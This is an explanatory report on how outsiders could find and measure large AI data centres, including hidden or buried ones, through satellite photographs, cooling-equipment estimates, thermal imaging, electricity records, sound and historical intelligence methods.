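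Space for the computers is not the main difficulty. At 100 kilowatts per half square metre, racks drawing 100 MW would occupy about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court, although aisles and electrical equipment would need several times as much. Money may not be decisive either. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Larry Hall, who owns a bunker property firm, as saying that a new hardened bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. A shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $3.8 billion for 100 MW, so the shelter would add only about 5%.

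Time and cooling are greater obstacles. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Jones reports that underground sites need advanced cooling technology and are harder to maintain and expand. Few data-centre companies build them. The digging can also attract attention, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that various methods for detecting underground construction are already in use.

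The rock around a tunnel is cool, but it cannot absorb much heat for long. If the walls of a granite tunnel were 20°C warmer than the rock far behind them, each square metre of wall would conduct only about 5 watts into the rock after a year of steady operation. Absorbing 100 MW would therefore require about 20 square kilometres of wall. Flowing groundwater could remove more heat, but would carry it elsewhere.

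An underground reservoir can also absorb heat for a time. A reservoir of a million cubic metres, or 400 Olympic pools, would warm by 10°C in under five days if it took in 100 MW. It could cover a short interruption of the main cooling system, but to run continuously it would need a steady supply of cold water or its own way of releasing heat. In practice, a buried data centre of this size still needs air shafts or water pipes that reach the surface or a large body of water. Burying the computers changes the shape and location of these outlets and may make them harder to recognise.

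### Why states want hardened sites

Protection from attack has become an obvious reason to build underground. In early March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). These are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute.

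The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centres support enemy military and intelligence activities. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and nobody has publicly established whether the strikes affected military computing.

Cooling equipment is a particular weakness of data centres. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers. Abilene would be easy to disable this way because of the same equipment that makes it recognisable. A military therefore has a reason to shelter its cooling equipment even if it has no interest in secrecy.

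The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, says that a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned but the details were under continuous review for security and resilience. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public at the time, but two of Reuters' sources confirmed it.

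Russia has drawn similar conclusions from Ukrainian drone attacks on its data centres. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that in October the Ministry of Digital Development approved recommendations to put new strategic data centres underground or in bunkers and to make existing ones less visible from the air. A data centre counts as strategic if damage to it would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. In November ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) reported that the telecoms company Rostelecom was considering underground data centres with the mining company Nornickel, also to protect them from drones.

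These plans are public, so a buried data centre is not necessarily covert. But if more governments follow them, more military computing will sit behind concrete or rock, with fewer of the outdoor signs that make commercial sites easy to find. The Russian recommendations also include protective structures to keep the servers, cooling and power systems running, and any shelter over the cooling equipment must still let heat out.

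## What satellite photographs find and miss

Checking whether a building has a big enough outlet for its heat only helps someone who already suspects that building. The sceptics assume that satellites would find the building in the first place. Epoch AI, which keeps the best public catalogue of large AI data centres, examines many satellite pictures, but its researchers usually know about a site before they look at a picture of it.

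### From a news story to a building

The researchers get their leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and their own earlier list of computing clusters. Stargate Abilene was already on that list. The data firm Aterio reported a site called Goodnight, and the researchers first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times.

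The Mississippi lead narrowed the search only to Madison County. The researchers looked over the county in Google Earth and spotted a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. When browsing pictures fails, they use AI tools to search documents, and a permit often gives them a more precise address.

Occasionally a discovery starts with a satellite image. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. Even then, they were searching the park because of an earlier lead.

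Once researchers have a candidate site, they look for the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Identifying these takes much sharper images than finding a construction site. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground. That is enough to date when land was cleared or a roof completed, but a cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is only about half a pixel wide. In a commercial image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same fan is 18 pixels wide, and a researcher can count the fans on each unit. FAS considers 50-centimetre images sufficient for most of the equipment, but notes that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. Seeing no cooling towers in Sentinel-2 images is therefore no evidence that there are none.

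Permits and company disclosures supply some of the information that photographs miss. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and power. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower. Companies also volunteer information, which the owner of a covert site would not do. For example, the developer Crusoe published Abilene's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report.

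### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". The popular argument relies on cooling equipment to reveal that a site exists, whereas Epoch AI uses it mostly to estimate the power consumption of sites it has already found.

The measurement uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

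total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The researchers estimated each unit's capacity with a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment must also remove, so it lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Peak PUE is the ratio of total power to IT power at full capacity, rather than the average over a year.

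For example, if a site has 40 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, and the overhead is 1.1, the IT power would be 40 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 73 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would draw about 102 MW.

Google's data centre in Omaha provides a good check on the first part of this calculation. For the building with seven towers, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. That is about 30 MW per tower, four times as much as the 7 to 8 MW that many large towers remove, so a count of towers means little until someone has measured the fans. A permit document puts the nominal capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

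144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the size of the towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the catalogue's page for the site, lists 79 MW of IT power for each of the three working buildings. With an overhead of at most 1.2, the peak PUE that Epoch AI assumes for Google by default, 210.5 MW would imply at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice the listed figure. Google may have installed spare capacity or sized the towers for the hottest days. Cooling capacity is better evidence of the maximum load a building could run than of its actual load.

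According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. It thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

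For well-documented sites, the researchers can narrow the range by comparing sources. At Abilene, they have six estimates of each building's total power, drawn from reported figures and from their cooling and chip models. The estimates run from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the tower model gave 1.5 GW for one building. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The usual margin of error doesn't cover this kind of mistake, since it applies only when the equipment has been identified correctly. If a similar mistake had inflated the estimate by only half, they might have missed it, especially at a site with no permits or company statements to check it against.

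### What the catalogue leaves out

Epoch AI launched the catalogue in November 2025 with more than a dozen sites, which it estimated held 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that coverage had reached about 27% by July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% in September, and the December estimate is 46%.

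| Date | Sites in the catalogue | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than a dozen | 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

These percentages are shares of the world's computing capacity, which is calculated from estimates of chip sales, not shares of the land searched. They rose partly because Epoch AI has been adding sites outside the United States, but new data centres also opened during those 13 months.

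The missing 54% does not measure hidden computing either. The researchers work through the largest sites first and, with some exceptions, leave out those that opened before 2024. They acknowledge that they will miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing. Coverage also varies greatly by country. Only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese, according to *The Build-out*, Globaia's visualisation of Epoch AI's data. Globaia attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources, and warns against treating the data as a map of where companies are building.

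Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings as an AI data centre only if it runs hardware specialised for AI, so a military data centre full of ordinary processors and storage would not qualify, even if its address were public.

Absence from the catalogue is very weak evidence against a covert site, because most discoveries begin with a company or a journalist announcing the site. If the catalogue had a 5% chance of listing a covert site, a figure chosen only for illustration, absence would lower a 10% probability that one exists to 9.5% by Bayes' rule. Using a 46% chance instead would lower it to 5.7%, or to between 7.2% and 2.3% at the two ends of the interval, but would wrongly assume that a covert site is as likely to appear in the catalogue as any other AI computing. Absence is much better evidence against an ordinary commercial site of a gigawatt in the United States, because companies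 tend to announce those and local newspapers write about them.

### Looking without a lead

FAS studied two known data centres to find out what satellite images add to official information. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman and said that construction had begun. A free satellite image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed ground, which supports the claim. In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and in August the steel was still only nearing completion. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, at least for the first phase, and FAS finds the later date much more consistent with the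 images.

The second case was xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. FAS also estimated the capacity of a new substation by comparing it with one of similar size that the local utility had said supplied 150 MW. The utility's later statements broadly confirmed the estimate.

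Both owners had made claims that anyone with recent pictures could check. A state that suspects a particular building can likewise test what the owner says about the size and progress of the work without entering the site. Neither case tests whether someone could have found the data centre without a lead. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. FAS could connect them with a data centre because it knew what came later.

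FAS says that even sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, the focus of its study, may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where they are. A nearby substation may serve another customer. Smaller data centres can occupy existing buildings with none of the usual signs, and clouds can block the view for long periods in some regions.

Cost is another obstacle. FAS prices commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The United States has about 9.1 million square kilometres of land, so photographing all of it once would cost nearly $140 million even at the lowest price, and someone would then have to examine the images. An intelligence agency with its own satellites avoids much of this expense, but it rarely publishes what it finds. A search could also skip most empty land, for example by keeping to areas near large power lines, but it might then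 miss a site with its own power supply.

Satellite photographs can reveal a data centre more easily during construction than during operation. According to FAS, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and the work changes a large area of ground, which ordinary satellite pictures record well. Once the building is finished, little may change outside except the cars. An investigator who becomes suspicious of a building years later can still check archived pictures of its foundations, which may indicate how many rows of racks the owner planned.

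### A program that looks for data centres

A computer could examine far more pictures than a team of analysts. FAS describes automatic detection of data centres as "primarily conceptual at present", but at least one researcher has tried it. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to test whether satellite images can reveal data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site in its test above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

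These results are the main empirical support for the view that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report the 100% detection rate but not the number of sites it is based on, which greatly affects how strong the evidence is. If the program's true detection rate is r, the chance that it detects all of n sites is rⁿ. By the usual standard, a true rate is compatible with a perfect result if it would produce one at least 5% of the time. The lowest compatible rate is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100.

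The four misses are also easy to overinterpret, because by the same standard a program that could detect up to 53% of small sites might miss four in a row. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten separately expect a change around there because large cooling plant becomes economic above 5 to 10 MW. That makes a threshold of about 10 MW plausible for sites with such equipment, but the program could miss a much larger air-cooled building with nothing on its roof.

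The program could also mark many ordinary buildings by mistake, even if its detection rate is high. Data centres are much rarer than cooling towers, so false alarms could be an even bigger problem in a national search than they were in Utah.

The test's most important limitation for finding covert sites is that it included none that anyone was known to be hiding. Clymer could compare the results with each site's power capacity, so somebody must already have identified the sites and estimated their size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect. They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e are "still mostly detectable" if nobody hides them. This seems reasonable for conventional sites, but one test of unknown size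 can't support a much stronger claim.

### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, where permits and local news are plentiful. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a large campus in China, where researchers have less information.

The campus has three zones, West, South and North, on land where villages once stood. All three contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye found dense groups of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on the roofs in the West and South zones. In the North zone, one building had three towers and several small chillers, and another had no discernible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed for at least six months. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same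 space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out.

Missing cooling equipment is strong evidence in this case because Cottier and Bye would very likely have seen the equipment if it had been there. They knew exactly where to look, had sharp enough pictures, and could see what the same owner had installed on matching buildings nearby. A search for an unknown building somewhere in China would have none of these advantages.

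The model gave a total IT power capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling. Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the computers were running. One image appeared to show condensed water vapour above at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts". Many imaging satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour, while a stationary fan looks normal.

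Epoch AI used these signs to date the opening of each building. Coloured fans indicated that the first was running by June 2025. In March 2026 vapour was visible above some of its towers but not above those of a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building had coloured fans and cars parked outside, and a third had coloured fans in August. The fourth had shown no signs of operation, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December. Epoch AI had weaker evidence for the first building at Omaha, where it inferred the opening from the time since builders completed the roof and surrounding equipment.

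The three working buildings have an estimated 170 MW of IT power. The unopened fourth building explains part of the difference from 286 MW, and empty racks appear to explain the rest. Epoch AI applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for data centres in the area, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly what it expects once the fourth building opens. Nobody could have detected the empty racks from the cooling equipment, because an owner can install it long before filling the racks.

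Cottier and Bye could not see the chips, so to estimate computing capacity they inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming that four months pass between a chip's sale and its first use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 at the time. It is now nearer 5.5%, because Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100 equivalents.

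Horinger tested how well outsiders could measure a site in a less open country, but they did not have to find it first, because its existence was public. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. Huawei's own documents indicated that the campus had servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models, and a local government announcement recorded the completion of the fourth building. Although nobody had hidden the campus, its first building had been running for about 17 months when Cottier and Bye published their detailed estimate.

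Cottier and Bye also searched for AI data centres across China's major hubs and examined several of the largest in depth. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search makes it less likely that those hubs contain another open site of that size, but it provides little evidence about whether a military site exists elsewhere.

One of the two is in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and belongs to the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its IT power at 221 MW and its computing capacity at 123,000 H100e. It describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

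## Heat, electricity and sound measured from outside

Most of what outsiders know about Huawei's campus comes from photographs, but these are less certain evidence of how heavily the computers there were used. Running computers give off heat, draw current and make noise. Instruments outside the site can detect all three, some from orbit and others only from nearby.

### What a thermal image measures

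Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a warmer surface emits more. A thermal camera on a satellite records this radiation, so it measures the temperature of the surfaces in its view, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains. It barely detects warm air, because it works at wavelengths that pass through air. Data centres release nearly all their heat into moving air or water, so the camera can detect the casing of a chiller or the tank of a transformer but misses most of the heat leaving the site.

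The free images are also coarse. *HeatCast* (2026), a dataset of surface temperatures in 124 American cities, draws on the Landsat satellites, which measure heat in squares 100 metres wide. The data come on a 30-metre grid, but this adds no detail. A Landsat satellite passes over a given place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), and clouds block the view on some passes. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which fit into one Landsat pixel.

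Suppose a block of cooling equipment 10 metres square is 30°C warmer than the ground around it. It covers 1% of a Landsat pixel, so it raises the pixel's average temperature by only about 0.3°C, which would be easy to miss among sunlit roofs and car parks. In a SatVu image the same block covers about eight pixels and stands out at close to its actual temperature.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because their heat is difficult to mask. The heat has to come out, but if enough air or water carries it, that air or water can be only slightly warmer than its surroundings. A cooling tower also releases much of its heat by evaporating water, which does not raise the temperature, so some of the sites with the most conspicuous towers may look fairly cool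 in infrared. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that underground sites and large bodies of water limit the method.

### Observations of working sites

The best-known thermal image of a computing site shows a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) presents it as proof that thermal images can show which substation units, cooling systems and generators are under load. The company also says such images often reveal a data centre's opening days or weeks before any announcement. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the image distinguishes active parts of the mine from dormant ones, but attributes this claim to SatVu. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the image with the mine's own records.

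The image was probably old as well. Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) described it in December 2025 as showing "near-real-time activity". But SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, had stopped working in December 2023, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), and its second reached orbit only on 30 March 2026, according to *Satellite*, an entry in a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) database. Unless SatVu used somebody else's satellite, the image must date from 2023. An image that old can still show how much detail the camera resolves, but not what the mine was doing in December 2025.

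SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported in June that HotSat-2 had begun commercial work. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says the satellite captured activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. This example suggests that heat can reveal when a known plant is running.

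Finding an unknown plant is much harder. Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so imaging all the land in the United States once would take nearly 570,000 scenes. Thick cloud also blocks infrared, although the company advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". An aircraft could fly lower and take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace.

The best source of measurements by people who do not sell images is a study of Phoenix by David Sailor and two colleagues. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how they fixed fast temperature sensors to cars and drove around four data centres between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. Using several cars let them measure the air temperature upwind and downwind of each site at the same time.

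Air left the data centres' condensers 8 to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air. Air downwind of the sites averaged 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind, with a maximum difference of about 2.2°C, and the warming was detectable up to about half a kilometre from the perimeter. So even a site of more than 100 MW may warm the air a few streets away by less than a degree. An investigator could use this method to check whether a suspected building is releasing heat, but would need to know the wind direction and measure within about half a kilometre of the site. Sailor's team also knew beforehand where the data centres were.

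Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result in *The data heat island effect*. They matched satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, with the opening dates of what they call AI hyperscalers, or very large AI data centres. From a database of more than 11,000 locations, they kept 8,472 outside dense cities and compared the surface temperature at each after opening with the average of the preceding years. They report a mean rise of about 2°C, and 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away. If that were right, an analyst could find hidden data centres by looking for sudden warming in free satellite data.

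Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, points out that the analysis attributes the warming to waste heat only implicitly. The blogger Masley argues that the study "does not at all show what the authors claim". A rough calculation supports this objection. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, or 64 square kilometres, the heat of a 10 MW data centre comes to 0.16 watts per square metre, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that ground typically absorbs.

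Most of the 11,000 sites must also be smaller than 10 MW. The 2023 estimate of about 500 larger sites worldwide is probably too low, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, but even its upper bound is only 1,325. The warming appears suddenly when a site opens, although operators tend to fill their racks gradually. Marinoni and colleagues compare each place with its own past rather than with new warehouses on similar land, so replacing fields with roofs and asphalt could account for part of the warming. The study is therefore not good evidence that satellites can detect data centres by the warming around them.

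### Activity and purpose

Thermal images are most useful for checking whether the equipment is working, which is hard to tell from ordinary photographs. If all 40 air-cooled chillers on a campus were as cool as the ground on a hot afternoon, the campus would be very unlikely to be running near full power. Warm chillers would show that something inside was producing heat, but not what it was or whom it served.

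The heat is the same whether the chips are training an AI system, forecasting the weather or mining bitcoin. A thermal image of Rockdale could look much the same as one of an AI data centre with the same cooling equipment. A warm transformer shows only that current is flowing through it.

### The electricity record

A data centre draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, so an analyst with hourly meter readings can pick out a data centre's flat load fairly easily. Total electricity use also limits how much computing the site can do. A site that uses 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year averages 100 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, that would run about 95,000 H100e with Abilene's efficiency but only 37,000 with Horinger's. Even with perfect meter readings, estimates of computing capacity therefore vary by more than a factor of two if the analyst doesn't know which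 chips are inside.

The local electricity company has the best data, which its own government can usually obtain. A foreign government cannot count on the company's cooperation, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might get grid data through espionage or place its own devices to measure activity on the grid. A private researcher would normally have neither option.

Many other customers have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they too are buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reaches 500 MW. A flat 100 MW load in an unmarked building would deserve an explanation, but the building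 might be a bitcoin mine. Far more ordinary customers have flat loads of a few megawatts.

If a military base has a single power connection, the meter measures the data centre's use together with that of the housing, workshops and runways. An extra 150 MW would be obvious in that total, but an extra 5 MW might be mistaken for a new hangar and some air conditioning.

Power records can reveal a data centre that satellite pictures miss, because a building that looks like a warehouse from above may still have a very unusual electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, so that combining them narrows the list of candidates more than using either alone. That assumption is reasonable for a site nobody is hiding, but an owner who disguises the building would probably try to disguise the bill as well, and both methods would then tend to fail at the same sites.

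### Power from the site itself

A site that generates its own electricity leaves no grid record. Koopmanschap and Barten call this a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators may make such sites ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. According to the same report, secretly setting up hundreds of megawatts would be "non-trivial" for a state but seems feasible.

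Generating the power on site creates other signs, however. Consider a data centre that needs 100 MW in total and gets it from engines or turbines that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity. They burn 250 MW of fuel, and the site has to get rid of 250 MW of heat instead of 100. Diesel contains about 36 megajoules a litre, so the generators use

250 ÷ 36 ≈ 7 litres a second

or 600,000 litres a day. That is about 20 road tankers every day for as long as the computers run. Natural gas would come by pipeline, at about 600,000 cubic metres a day, and somebody would have to build the pipeline and account for the gas.

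Gas turbines also release exhaust at several hundred degrees, which is much easier for a thermal camera to detect than air 10°C warmer than its surroundings. They are visible in ordinary photographs too, as xAI's turbines in Memphis were. A reactor needs no daily fuel deliveries and produces no smoke, but it typically turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 100 MW supply would add some 200 MW of waste heat. A gigawatt site may be even harder to hide if it has its own power station, because an observer can look for both the station and the data centre.

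### A power grid in a magazine photograph

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making at secret plants in the Ural mountains. A plant's output was directly proportional to the electricity it used, so analysts could estimate production if they could estimate power use. But the Soviet authorities treated electricity in the region as a secret and censored everything published about it.

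*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), published in the CIA's journal and released by the agency in 1994, describes a photograph that the analyst Charles Reeves found in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* in August 1958. Reeves had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. The photograph showed the control room of the Urals power system in Sverdlovsk, with a wall-sized diagram of power stations, lines and substations. The censor had covered the names and meters with tape and cropped the edges of the picture.

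Reeves had never seen a Russian control room and didn't know what the symbols meant. He first recognised one long board as the Kama hydroelectric station, because a diagram in a Soviet trade journal showed the same arrangement of lines. He then used published accounts of new lines to identify the next stations. A British delegation had visited two power stations in 1957 and seen five generators at one and eight at the other. The boards he had matched to them had five and eight dots, so each dot was probably a generator.

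He then checked the diagram against everything else he could find. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Camera balloons that had drifted over the Urals showed where power lines cut through the forest. One Soviet book said that the first line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached not Sverdlovsk but Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.

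In April 1959, eight months after he found the photograph, Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. He also estimated 150 MW, give or take 30%, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and the Nizhnyaya Tura complex. The pictures showed that his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10% too high. Cloud covered Kyshtym, so his estimate there went unchecked.

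Verkh Neyvinsk used about as much power as one of today's largest AI campuses, and Reeves measured it without access to the site or its meters. He succeeded because a supply that large needs lines and substations that affect the whole regional network. All three atomic sites had large substations that no city needed, and a modern analyst could look for the same mismatch.

The case is weaker evidence that such methods can find an unknown site. The CIA already knew or suspected where the atomic plants were, and Reeves's task was to estimate their power. His method also relied on their connection to the public grid. The power estimates didn't show what a site was for. For example, an estimate of "up to 100 megawatts" for Nizhnyaya Tura could not reveal that the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons there.

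CIA economists meanwhile estimated how much electricity a region produced, subtracted what ordinary users needed and assigned the remainder to atomic plants. Wasil and colleagues propose a related method for data centres, citing economists who compare China's reported growth with its energy use. Subtraction works only if the remainder is larger than the error in the totals. If a region uses 5,000 MW and the analyst's figure could be off by 3%, a 150 MW data centre is no bigger than the possible error.

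### Sound, vibration and radar

People who live near data centres often hear them, but the sound fades quickly with distance. In the open, sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Noise of 70 decibels at 50 metres would drop to 44 at one kilometre and 30 at five, about the level of a quiet night in the country. Absorption by the air and ground would reduce it further. A microphone might detect the steady tone of fans or transformers even when it is quieter than the background noise, but only from nearby.

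Compressors and fans also shake the ground slightly, and electrical equipment gives off electromagnetic signals. Koopmanschap and Barten treat both, like sound, as ways to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors must be near the suspected site. They give no range in kilometres. Ground sensors would be most useful above a tunnel or bunker, where a camera would show nothing, though the owner could mount the machines on dampers to weaken the vibration.

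Radar satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up and build images from the echoes of microwaves they send out, so they work at night and through cloud. They can track the construction of a building where ordinary satellites rarely get a clear view, and they are very good at spotting ships. But they do not detect heat, and a finished data centre produces much the same echo whether its computers are on or off.

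### A data centre on the seabed

An underwater site is the hardest case for all these methods. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. Such a site would have no cooling towers, chillers or fans in the open air, because cold seawater would absorb the heat directly.

Teague and colleagues imagine an underwater data centre of 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, about 35 metres down and spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has built anything close to this size. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander runs a wind-powered site near Shanghai that was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, but part of it stands above the water.

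To find out whether the heat would show at the surface, they used a version of the sum that gives the water flow for a river-cooled site:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × mixing depth)

They assumed 200 MW of heat, a site only 100 metres wide and mixing through just 10 metres of water, all of which favour detection. With these values, a current of 0.17 metres a second limits the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of sea surface temperature. Currents in open coastal water are usually much faster, and at 0.5 metres a second the same formula gives 0.1°C. They conclude that a thermal satellite would probably miss the site.

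The warming would be greater in a lake or sheltered inlet. If the water moves at 5 millimetres a second, the calculated rise is about 0.7°C even when 150 MW of heat spreads through the full depth. The rise could reach 2.4°C in summer, when warm surface water mixes little with the cold water below. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres, but that station has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface from a single point.

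HotSat-2's sharper images cannot show the true temperature of the sea. Measuring that requires two infrared channels at longer wavelengths, which let analysts correct for water vapour in the air. The satellites that have these channels take much coarser images.

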